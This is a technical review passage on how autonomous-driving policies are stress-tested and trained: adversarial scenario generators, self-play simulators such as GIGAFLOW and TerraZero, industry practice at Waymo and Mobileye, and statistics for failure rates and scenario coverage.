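Adaptive stress testing accounts for how often scenarios occur by looking for the most likely way for a system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that likelihood matters because a search can almost always find some failure, such as an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment. They used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

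The search is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the learner controls the surroundings. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a version where it controls a pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. Its reward is

- 0 when the drive ends in a failure
- −10,000 − 1,000 · d if time runs out first, where d is the distance between the car and the pedestrian
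- −M at every other step, where M measures how unusual the pedestrian's movement and the sensor noise are

The learner therefore gets the highest total by causing a crash with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

A likely crash can still be unavoidable. The car was usually not at fault in the crashes that the standard method found. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove by. Corso and colleagues then changed the reward to count only crashes in which the car had broken rules about safe distances and proper responses. In most of the crashes found this way, the car had been driving improperly for more than a quarter of the time. The method tended to find the same failure repeatedly, so they also tested a bonus for crashes unlike those already found.

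Lee and colleagues' differential version is another way to avoid inventing crashes that aren't the driver's fault. It runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely situation in which one fails and the other doesn't. Since the other system stayed safe, the failure was probably avoidable.

None of these versions takes severity into account. In the invented four-scenario table, the most common failure, a parking scrape, happens 50 times as often as a failure with the child but causes only a thirtieth as much expected harm. A search for likely failures would tend to find the scrape first.

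### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An unavoidable crash teaches the policy nothing about what to do in that moment. Many reinforcement-learning methods change a policy in the direction E[∇ log π(a | s) · J], which makes actions with high returns more likely. If every action leads to the same crash, J is a constant and can be taken outside the average:

J · Σ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = J · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = J · ∇ 1 = 0

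The average update is zero, although individual updates still add noise.

Unavoidable crashes do damage through what the policy learns about the moments before them. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across traffic. Turning earns 10 points, a crash loses 100 and waiting earns nothing. If one turn in 1,000 ends in a crash that no driver could have avoided, the expected loss from crashes is 0.1 points and turning is worthwhile. If the generator raises the rate to one in five, the expected loss is 20 points and the best policy is never to turn. This is the problem of false odds again, and it makes the policy drive timidly.

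To prevent it, *From Attacks to Curricula* adds a solvability condition to the generator's task:

min_ψ E[J(π_θ, φ′)] subject to max_π J(π, φ′) ≥ δ

At least one policy π must achieve a return of δ or more in the altered scene. The threshold has to require progress as well as safety. Otherwise the turning scenario would count as solvable, because a car can avoid crashing by waiting forever.

Nobody can try every possible policy, so a program has to approximate the condition. *ScenePilot* does so with physics. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so it can't stop for a stationary car 20 metres ahead. But in the second before impact, a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared would move it 2.5 metres, which may be enough to get past. *ScenePilot* combines braking and steering to score whether a crash is physically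 avoidable, then looks for avoidable situations in which the current policy still fails. The calculation assumes that drivers react instantly, so some of the scenarios it scores as avoidable will be too hard for any real system.

Training on these scenarios reduced the average collision rate from 85.4% to 7.2% on dangerous scenes along routes the policy had not practised. Scenes from ChatScene, an earlier generator, reduced it to 13.4%. But the researchers trained a separate policy for each of eight types of scenario, and in the main experiments they did not test them in ordinary traffic. Each policy also received only four numbers as input, one of which indicated whether a vehicle was in front. It had little information about a car coming from the side, so it may have avoided some collisions by being cautious in general.

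### Events that do not happen

A solvable scenario can still be a poor use of training time if nothing like it ever happens. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* provides the most direct evidence that implausible scenarios can do harm. Its method, COSTER, adds a vehicle to a recorded scene at the moment of a collision, then works backwards to reconstruct how it got there. An earlier method, Adv-BMT, also works backwards from a collision but places the vehicle at random, which often leads to an absurd path. COSTER first predicts where a vehicle would plausibly be.

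The researchers trained policies on 1,000 scenes from each of several methods, including SEAL, which uses learned driving skills to redirect vehicles already in the scene. They then tested the policies on both ordinary and high-risk scenes.

| Training scenes | Added or altered vehicle leaves the road | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, high-risk | Routes completed, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
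| Unaltered recordings | – | 17% | 32% | 68% |
| CAT | 12.3% | 18% | 33% | 67% |
| SEAL | 19.1% | 16% | 27% | 69% |
| Adv-BMT | 62.3% | 20% | 38% | 64% |
| COSTER, one path per scene | 10.2% | 15% | 24% | 71% |

The policy trained on Adv-BMT's scenes did worse than the one trained on unaltered recordings, even in the high-risk tests that adversarial training is supposed to help with. Implausible paths are a likely cause, but Adv-BMT's collisions also varied the least in where they struck the car. SEAL's vehicles left the road more often than CAT's, yet the policy trained on SEAL's scenes did better, so staying on the road can't be the only thing that matters.

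### AlignADV

*From Attacks to Curricula*, published in June 2026, describes AlignADV, which controls both which scenarios the generator makes and which ones the policy practises. The experiments used 382 recorded Waymo scenes for training and 98 for testing, each nine seconds long.

The generator begins as a network that predicts traffic. For each scene, it proposes 32 paths that another vehicle might take. A rule-based expert then drives through each version of the scene, and a path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The program pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones and trains the generator to prefer the solvable ones. If every path for a scene is unsolvable, the program trains the generator to prefer those on which the expert gets further.

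This step uses direct preference optimisation, a technique from the training of language models. If w is the preferred path, l is the other one, G is the generator and G₀ is its original version, training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(G(w) / G₀(w)) − log(G(l) / G₀(l)) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the generator may move from its original version. The loss falls as the generator makes w more likely and l less likely than they were under the original version.

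Preference training reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, or from 3.95% to 0.13% of the paths generated, with 32 paths in each of the 480 scenes. The scenarios stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds, and almost as varied. In training, however, the program chooses the path most likely to cause a collision, so without preference training, well over 4% of the scenarios the policy would have practised may have been unsolvable.

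The expert is an imperfect test of whether a scenario can be solved. It has access to the exact future path of every other vehicle, so it can brake for a car that a real system couldn't yet detect. But it mostly responds to danger by braking and otherwise follows its lane, so it may reject scenarios that a driver could escape by swerving.

The second part of AlignADV predicts whether the current policy would succeed in a scenario, which saves simulating it. The predictor receives a "behavioural fingerprint" of the policy, made up of its actions in 149 fixed test situations. It also receives 20 moments from an earlier drive through the same scenario, with the actions the current policy would take at those moments and estimates of how well those actions would turn out. The predictor was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the best simple rule. The fingerprint contributed little,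 since accuracy without it was 72.8%. Of the 10% of cases where the predictor was most confident of failure, 88.5% were failures.

A scenario with a predicted chance of success p̂ gets a sampling weight of 1 − p̂. Three scenarios with predicted success rates of 0%, 50% and 90% would get 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of the practice. Learnability would give the first scenario none. AlignADV therefore depends heavily on its solvability filter, because an unsolvable scenario that the filter missed would get the most practice. Training starts with unaltered scenes, and the program makes new adversarial versions increasingly often, reaching 90% of drives halfway through training and staying at that level.

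The table compares AlignADV with training on unaltered recordings, with CAT, and with three simpler ways of sampling from AlignADV's solvable scenarios. The last column gives the number of training steps needed to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%.

| Training | Crashes, normal | Route completion, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completion, adversarial | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
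| Recordings only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% | Not reached |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% | 950,002 |
| Solvable, random sampling | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% | 692,842 |
| Solvable, sampling by fixed difficulty | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% | 876,497 |
| Solvable, sampling by past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% | 913,249 |
| Full AlignADV | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% | 564,274 |

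AlignADV had the fewest crashes in both kinds of traffic. It also had the highest route completion rate in both, so the policy didn't avoid crashes just by driving too cautiously to finish its routes.

The 40.6% saving in training steps is relative to CAT and depends on the chosen threshold, a crash rate of 16%. CAT only just got below it, finishing at 15.95%, so a slightly higher threshold might have shown a much smaller saving. Compared with random sampling from the same solvable scenarios, the full method saved 19%. Neither saving accounts for the simulation needed beforehand to train the generator and the predictor.

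The improvement in safety is also uncertain. The difference between CAT and AlignADV in normal traffic is about four of the 98 test scenes, and results varied by one to two percentage points between training runs. Even the best policy crashed in more than a tenth of ordinary nine-second scenes, so the experiment can't show whether the method would help a system that already drives well.

CAT improved ordinary driving in this experiment but not in COSTER's, although both used Waymo scenes in the same simulator. CAT's benefit seems to depend on details such as which scenes the policy practises and how training mixes them.

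*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* also trains its driving policy on adversarial versions of Waymo scenes. Interventions by an expert give the policy examples of responses that work, even if all the policy's own attempts have failed.

### Three other attackers from 2026

Other researchers have changed what the attacker aims for or what it can alter. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which tries to lower the policy's whole reward instead of only trying to cause collisions. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) changes the speeds of nearby road users, when they appear and the car's starting state. CARRL, the method in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, disturbs what the car perceives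 and leaves the traffic unchanged. The table shows how the resulting policies drove without an attacker.

| Method | Safety in ordinary driving | Progress in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% crashes, against 20.9% after training on recordings | 74.2% route completion, against 69.2% |
| Threat-guided perturbation | 99.8% of scenes free of at-fault collisions | Not reported |
| CARRL | No collisions, the same as a standard policy | Average speed 10.98 m/s, against 12.97 m/s |

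ADV-0 is the best evidence that adversarial training can improve ordinary driving. The test results are averages over six learning algorithms, with five training runs each. CAT's crash rate in the same test was 18.3%. The improvement extended to rare, high-risk scenes from real recordings. When the other vehicles in those scenes could react, the ADV-0 policies had near-misses in 63% of the scenes, compared with 83% for CAT policies and 90% for policies trained on recordings.

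ADV-0's ideal attacker chooses a path Y for another vehicle with probability

P_adv(Y) ∝ P_prior(Y) · exp(−J(π_θ, Y) / τ)

P_prior(Y) is the probability of the path in ordinary traffic, and a lower τ makes the attacker more aggressive. Suppose the other vehicle either keeps its lane, with a prior probability of 99% and a return of 1 for the policy, or cuts in, with a prior probability of 1% and a return of 0. The attacker cuts in 1.2% of the time at τ = 5, barely more than in ordinary traffic, 2.7% of the time at τ = 1, and 99.6% of the time at τ = 0.1. In the experiments, the policy learned best at τ = 0.1, of the values tested. It learned less well when τ was close to zero, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training, and at τ = 5, where the attacks were too weak.

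This attacker tries to lower the return, so a developer could make it search for severe failures by setting a larger penalty for more harmful collisions. This would not work with an attacker that only counts collisions.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the policy's return in real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_adv − [√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)] · √D

V_max is the highest value any state can have, and D measures how far the attacker's traffic differs from the model of ordinary traffic. At a typical discount factor of γ = 0.99, the amount subtracted is 140 · V_max · √D. This exceeds V_max unless D is below about 0.00005, which would allow hardly any attack. The evidence for ADV-0 therefore comes from its experiments.

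Hu and colleagues' method uses factors such as time to collision and distance from the road's edge to score how much more threatening a drive becomes when the program alters the scene. The policy needed about half the simulated driving distance of ordinary training to learn to avoid collisions. On the harder, synthetic scenes of a public benchmark, it avoided at-fault collisions in 96.7% of drives, compared with 94.5% for the best previous method.

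However, all three reported measures concern safety. A car that hardly moved would rarely be at fault in a collision, so the results can't rule out timid driving. The comparison of different versions of the method is also unreliable, because the figures for three versions are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for three unrelated systems.

CARRL is the clearest example of timid driving. At the one simulated junction tested, its policy turned left without a collision every time, but it drove 15% more slowly than a standard policy that also had no collisions. The researchers consider the slower driving acceptable in exchange for robustness. When an attacker slightly distorted what the car perceived at a few critical moments, CARRL crashed in 3.7% of drives and the standard policy in 82%. At the strongest distortion, CARRL's collision rate was 38.7%, compared with 61.3% for the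 next-best method.

Whether the slower driving is worthwhile depends on how often such distortions happen. The attacker in this experiment calculates exactly which error would make the policy accelerate or brake at the wrong time, and ordinary sensor noise is very unlikely to match it. If the distortions almost never occur, driving more slowly adds little safety.

Adversarial training can also make a policy reckless. A policy trained with DARRL, an earlier method that continuously disturbs the car's perception, crashed in 18% of drives with no attacker present and drove almost as fast as the standard policy. The CARRL paper attributes this to too little undisturbed driving in training. CARRL draws half of each training batch from undisturbed moments.

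## Does enough simulated driving make prioritising unnecessary?

Curricula and adversarial generators help a policy learn from less driving, which matters only if the amount of driving is limited. If simulation were fast enough, a developer could fill a map with random traffic and let the policy drive for thousands of simulated years, meeting hard situations by chance. The best evidence that this can work comes from GIGAFLOW, an Apple simulator described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025).

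### A billion miles in ten days

GIGAFLOW gives the policy the shape of the road and the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users rather than rendered images, so eight graphics processors can simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the price at under $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run costs less than $8,000.

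The program generates scenarios without scripts. For each simulated world, it stretches, skews or flips one of eight synthetic maps, places up to 150 road users on it at random and gives them random destinations. One policy controls all the road users, from pedestrians to lorries, and learns from their combined experience. Researchers call this self-play, and programs have used it to master games such as Go.

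Self-play produces hard interactions because the other cars improve along with the learner. Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together. An untrained policy drives both into it and they collide. Once the policy has learned to brake, both cars may stop and block the road, so it has to learn when to go first. When it goes first without hesitating, it has to deal with other cars that do the same.

Each road user also receives its own reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. A car's inputs include its own weights but not those of other road users, so the policy cannot rely on other drivers being careful.

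Some skills took a lot of practice. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway. After about 3 million kilometres of training, cars in the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 90 million they did so reliably. Merging three streams of traffic at a road closure took the full 1.6 billion kilometres.

### How often the policy fails

The policy beat the best specialised system on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 94.7 against 88.3 on CARLA, 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.16 against 94.3 on scenes from Waymo's recordings.

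The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In 44,097 Waymo scenes it had 187 collisions, of which they judged five avoidable. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the total distance is under 4,410 kilometres, which means at least one avoidable collision per 900 kilometres.

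In a separate test, the policy travelled an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But all the other road users in this test were copies of the same policy, with reward weights that put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement. The Waymo benchmark includes difficult turns and simulated drivers that sometimes swerve into the car, which explains part of the difference between the two results. Even so, the results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, which suggests that the 3 million kilometre figure depends heavily on how the other road users behave.

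A fifth of the policy's infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues treat these as a limitation of the benchmark and argue that preventing them would require drastic overfitting. A pedestrian who ignores a swerving car is unrealistic, but children do run out without looking, and the child stepping out had the most avoidable harm of the four invented scenarios. Developers should therefore be slow to dismiss these cases.

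### Self-play with camera images

A policy that receives exact positions cannot drive a real car on its own, because another system has to extract those positions from sensor data. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a network that plans directly from images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. It renders images about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that reconstructs real streets.

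Even with such simple images, reinforcement learning was too expensive for a large network, so they split the training into three stages:

1. A small "teacher" policy learns by self-play from exact positions, over 25 billion steps.
2. A "student" network drives every vehicle using the box images. In each situation the student reaches, the teacher shows what it would have done, and the student learns to match it. This takes 150 million steps.
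3. The part of the student that interprets images learns to handle real photographs, using pairs of a photograph and a box drawing of the same scene. The part that plans stays fixed.

In the second stage, the student practises recovering from its own mistakes, which is not possible in ordinary imitation of recorded drivers. In a comparison using a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same score.

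On HUGSIM, the finished self-play policy scored 38.5 out of 100, while the same network trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7. A simpler version of the network gained much more from self-play, scoring 33.2 with it and 20.7 with imitation. But in the most hostile scenes the imitating network did better, scoring 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to drive fast and outrun vehicles trying to hit it, whereas the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck. Across all the tests, the imitating network collided at 5.27 metres per second on average and the self-play policy at 1.95. For the same car, the higher speed means more than seven times the kinetic energy, a large difference in severity that the score does not reflect.

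On a second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, self-play beat plain imitation by 50.1 to 48.3, but imitation with added simulated examples of recovery reached 54.7. The people who prepared those examples favoured ones that score well on this benchmark's measure, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to self-play. The comparison also shows how much targeted examples can help.

### Someone still chooses what can happen

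Somebody has to set the distribution that random generation draws from. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. They switched off all the traffic lights in a fifth of episodes. They also kept red lights to 10 seconds or less, because a policy that values quick rewards might otherwise learn to run the light. These are decisions about which situations to practise and how often, although they are expressed as ranges instead of a list of scenes.

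After simulating a batch of driving, their program discards every moment that turned out almost exactly as the policy's value estimates predicted. This removes about 80% of the data and raises the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. The policies also seemed to become more robust. So the strongest case for volume relies on prioritising too, though the program chooses among moments it has already simulated rather than among scenarios to simulate.

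No amount of driving produces something that the simulator cannot represent. GIGAFLOW describes another vehicle by its size, position and movement. A school bus displaying its stop signals would look the same to the policy as any other large stationary vehicle, so the policy could not learn to wait for it even in ten billion kilometres. Rowe and colleagues list debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting among the things that Gigapixel's boxes cannot show, and its starting scenes all come from nuPlan's recordings.

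Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), at the self-driving software company Applied Intuition, try to fill some of these gaps in *TerraZero*. They point out that GIGAFLOW leaves out roadworks, crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb and people crossing the road away from crossings. Their simulator adds all of these at random to real maps. TerraZero scored 94.19 on the nuPlan benchmark, barely ahead of GIGAFLOW's 93.8. On InterPlan, a set of 80 rare and difficult scenes, it scored 70.87, while the best previous system scored 63.66.

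Wu and colleagues attribute the InterPlan result to the added scenes. They may well be right, but TerraZero also differs from earlier systems in its maps and learning method, and GIGAFLOW has no published InterPlan score to compare with. InterPlan consists largely of roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and blocked lanes, much like the scenes TerraZero practised. The result therefore supports adding known hazards to random traffic, but offers little evidence about hazards nobody thought to add.

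### Copies can agree on the wrong rules

Self-play has another weakness that more realistic simulated surroundings would not fix. Simulated drivers that share a policy can settle on any convention that works among themselves, whether or not people follow it. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. In 63 tests, one vehicle approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another came from a side road with a give-way line. The vehicles never collided, but in 59% of cases the one on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line, the behaviour changed in only one test. This is harmless when both vehicles run the same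 policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and the policy might pull out in front of them.

The same policy sometimes ran red lights by driving round the stop line through the oncoming lane. The simulator penalised vehicles for crossing the line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected on CARLA. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from that simulator.

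Their policies scored between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW had scored 92 to 99. They had practised for 57 and 630 simulated years, against 9,500 for GIGAFLOW, and their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. But more practice did not always mean fewer collisions. The policy with 57 years collided in 2.2% of Waymo scenes, while the one with 630 years collided in 4.3%. The two used different network designs, and the better design evidently outweighed an elevenfold difference in practice.

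Human data may correct some of the odd conventions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human data. *SPACeR* instead rewards the policy for behaving like a model trained on recorded traffic. On a realism test reported by Wu and colleagues, *SPACeR*'s vehicles scored about the same as those of TerraZero, which used no human driving data (0.741 against 0.740). Its pedestrians and cyclists scored higher than TerraZero's (0.729 against 0.688). Recordings of people may therefore be most useful for simulating pedestrians and cyclists, who are also the most vulnerable in a collision.

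### What developers say they do

Waymo, a robotaxi developer, says it both simulates a large amount of driving and selects which driving to learn from. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a program called the Critic searches the journeys of Waymo's cars for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains on those. It also uses reinforcement learning in simulation. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines tens of billions of miles of simulated driving. Waymo still maintains that there is "no substitute" for miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because simulations can hide situations that come up on real roads.

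Waymo uses a driving world model to simulate situations its cars have never encountered. The model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record as it drives. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos. The Waymo World Model produces both camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and its users, or change what the car did in a recorded drive. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry blocking the road while facing the wrong way, and an elephant. A version that needs less computation can simulate longer scenes in large numbers.

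A world model lets a developer practise a wider range of scenarios, but a person or program still has to choose which ones to simulate. A developer can request an elephant on the road without knowing how often elephants appear there or how much harm a failure would do. Simulating a child behind a parked van is probably a better use of computer time, although it makes a duller demonstration.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers, relies on self-play without realistic images. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), its simulator can generate billions of hours of driving overnight and inject rare, high-risk scenarios "at high density". The volume is plausible, because at GIGAFLOW's speed about 270 machines with eight graphics processors each could simulate a billion hours in a ten-hour night.

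Mobileye's leaders have also argued against relying on volume. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) call scaling up data and computing useful but "too slow" for reaching very low error rates in rare, critical situations. They propose separating finding failures from fixing them, with help from an AI agent called Meteor. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* presents Meteor and a second tool, Genario, as ways to turn unusual cases into targeted training.

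Mobileye is promoting its own products, but independent results support the same conclusion. In the trend Zheng and colleagues found for imitation learning, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 200,000 times as much. They measured error as distance from a recorded path, so crash rates may follow a different trend.

These documents are much better evidence of what the companies do than of how well it works. Waymo reports fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure covers the whole service, including its sensors, maps and operating limits, so it does not isolate the effect of the choice of scenarios. Neither Waymo's account of the world model nor Mobileye's announcement of its simulator includes a before-and-after comparison of driving. Applied Intuition's published test scores for TerraZero all come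 from simulation.

### The price of waiting for rare events

If a simulator can produce an event, a developer can get ten times as many encounters with it either by simulating ten times as much driving or by making the event ten times as common. The four-scenario table shows what each approach requires. A full GIGAFLOW run covers about a billion miles, which would include only 20 wrong-way drivers at the table's frequencies. Suppose the policy needs 10,000 encounters with them.

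| Way of getting 10,000 encounters | Positions only | Photorealistic images, if 1,000 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| 500 full runs at natural frequencies | $4 million | $4 billion |
| One run with the event 500 times as common | $8,000 | $8 million |

If the simulator models only positions, a large company could afford the $4 million needed to wait for wrong-way drivers to appear. It would have little reason to, because the second method costs a five-hundredth as much and still leaves wrong-way drivers as rare as one per 100,000 miles. Waiting is not feasible if the simulator must also produce realistic images. GIGAFLOW did not rely on waiting either, because its random reward weights made driving against the traffic far more common than on real roads.

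For ordinary interactions between vehicles, more simulated driving can replace much of the work of choosing scenes. Koprulu and colleagues reached a 99% success rate with curricula, and uniform sampling eventually matched it, though the curricula took 77% less time. More driving helps less when the data is repetitive. For example, a policy trained on a random tenth of Waymo's logs did as well as one trained on all of them.

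However much driving is simulated, developers still have to decide to include school buses, debris or emergency scenes. More practice also doesn't fix a faulty reward. For example, another thousand years of it would probably have made the Tartu policy better at driving round the red light.

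## When can a system be confident in a situation it has practised?

By the time practice ends and the car goes on the road, the developer would like to claim that the policy drives well in the scenarios it practised, will drive well in similar ones, and can detect when a situation is unlike any of them. These claims need different kinds of evidence. For example, a policy could handle a thousand versions of a merge perfectly and still treat a flooded street as an ordinary wet one.

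### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose a policy drives a scenario 3,000 times, with small random variations, and never fails. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles without a failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate F is below about 0.1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 in that formula is almost exactly −3, there is a shortcut known as the rule of three. After n runs without a failure,

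F < 3/n, with 95% confidence

A single failure in the 3,000 runs weakens the limit to about 0.16%, and two failures weaken it to 0.21%.

In the invented four-scenario table, the best achievable policy fails in 0.5% of encounters with a child stepping out. Six hundred runs without a failure would support the claim that a policy is at least that good. But a policy that fails exactly 0.5% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 600 runs without a failure, so a developer who allows no failures will reject most policies that are only just good enough. It is better to plan a longer test and allow a few failures.

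The number of runs needed is seldom the obstacle in simulation. Ordinary braking has a failure rate of one in a million in the table, so confirming that rate takes 3 million runs without a failure. At ten seconds each, that is almost a year of driving, which GIGAFLOW could simulate in about 80 seconds. A simulator a thousand times slower would need most of a day.

Making sure that the runs count as evidence is harder, because the rule assumes that the developer did not pick the result after seeing it. Suppose training produces 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the developer tests them all and releases one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version before testing it on fresh runs.

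The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If the child steps out 20 metres ahead in all 3,000 runs, the results give no limit on the failure rate at 8 metres. If the developer made dangerous versions more common in the test than on the road, they need to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

Correlation is easier to miss. Suppose the 3,000 runs are really 30 recorded scenes, each driven 100 times with slightly different sensor noise. If the scene alone decides the outcome, there are only 30 independent results and the limit rises from 0.1% to almost 10%. In less extreme cases, a rough guide to the effective number of runs is

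n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · c)

where m is the number of runs per scene and c is the correlation between runs of the same scene. With m = 100 and c = 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, and the limit is 1.1%. Three thousand different scenes driven once each would give much better evidence for the same computing time.

### How later training can undo a skill

Even a sound result applies only to the version that the developer tested. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its skills, so an update that improves its response to a wrong-way driver also shifts its behaviour at crossings and in traffic queues. If the new training data contain no such cases, nothing corrects the shift. Researchers call a severe loss of skill from such an update catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues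 (2020) acknowledge that their method of learning from an expert during a drive is prone to it. Training on more data can therefore make a policy worse, and Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) start from this problem in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*.

Prioritised level replay gives some protection during training, because its staleness term brings back scenarios that the policy has not driven for a while. Developers also need to rerun the old scenarios on each new version before releasing it. They should do this even when the change is to software outside the driving policy, since Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a release that changed how they predicted what other road users would do.

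Repeating some runs exactly, with the same random variations, helps the developer find what changed when a run that used to succeed now fails. But the policy may have trained on those runs in the meantime, so the developer also needs versions of the situation it has never practised.

When a developer tests many types of scenario, some will pass by luck. If there are 200 types and the policy's failure rate in each is exactly 0.1%, about ten will pass a test that requires 3,000 runs without a failure. A different ten or so will pass after the next update. A few types moving from fail to pass is therefore weak evidence that the policy has improved.

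### How much of the range has the policy practised?

To argue that a policy will do well in similar scenarios, a developer first has to show that the practised ones span the range. Coverage measures attach a number to this. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sort recordings into categories, such as a car cutting in, and add tags for details, such as the presence of a truck. Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and suppose the developer wants at least n examples of every combination. Then

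coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over all combinations. Suppose the developer wants ten examples each of cars and trucks, both cutting in and braking ahead. If the recordings contain 50 cars and 4 trucks cutting in, and 200 cars and 10 trucks braking, the capped counts are 10, 4, 10 and 10. Coverage is 34 out of 40, or 85%, and another thousand cars would not raise it.

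De Gelder and colleagues tried this on more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones had filmed at six places on German motorways. They used ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% for n = 10 and, calculated from their counts, about 97% for n = 100. But the data had only 12 examples of one combination, in which the car changed lanes with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while another vehicle was moving to the right. Average coverage can therefore be high even when there are few examples of a scenario where an error would be serious.

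Their second measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one category, and it was about 75%. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised it to 100%. They point out that a developer could also reach 100% with just two categories, driving on a motorway and driving anywhere else. None of the 18 tags describes weather or pedestrians, so full coverage of these tags would not help a developer preparing a car for city streets in the rain.

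*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) measures coverage by counting combinations of features. Three features that can each be present or absent, such as oncoming traffic or a pedestrian crossing, give 2³ = 8 classes of scenario. A recording that contains only one of these classes has 12.5% coverage. Because some features depend on others, the paper arranges the features in a tree, where overtaking, for example, appears only under roads with several lanes.

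A larger tree was applied to 1,104 hours of simulated city driving, cut into 113,767 segments. The recordings covered every class of road layout and traffic sign after 12,233 segments. When traffic, weather and time of day were included, coverage reached only 26%, and 3,702 classes never appeared. Some of those classes may be impossible, because the tree does not rule out every contradictory combination.

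A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to be useful, so Schallau and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only five, including a stop sign with heavy traffic. A developer could generate those scenarios directly instead of waiting for random traffic to produce them.

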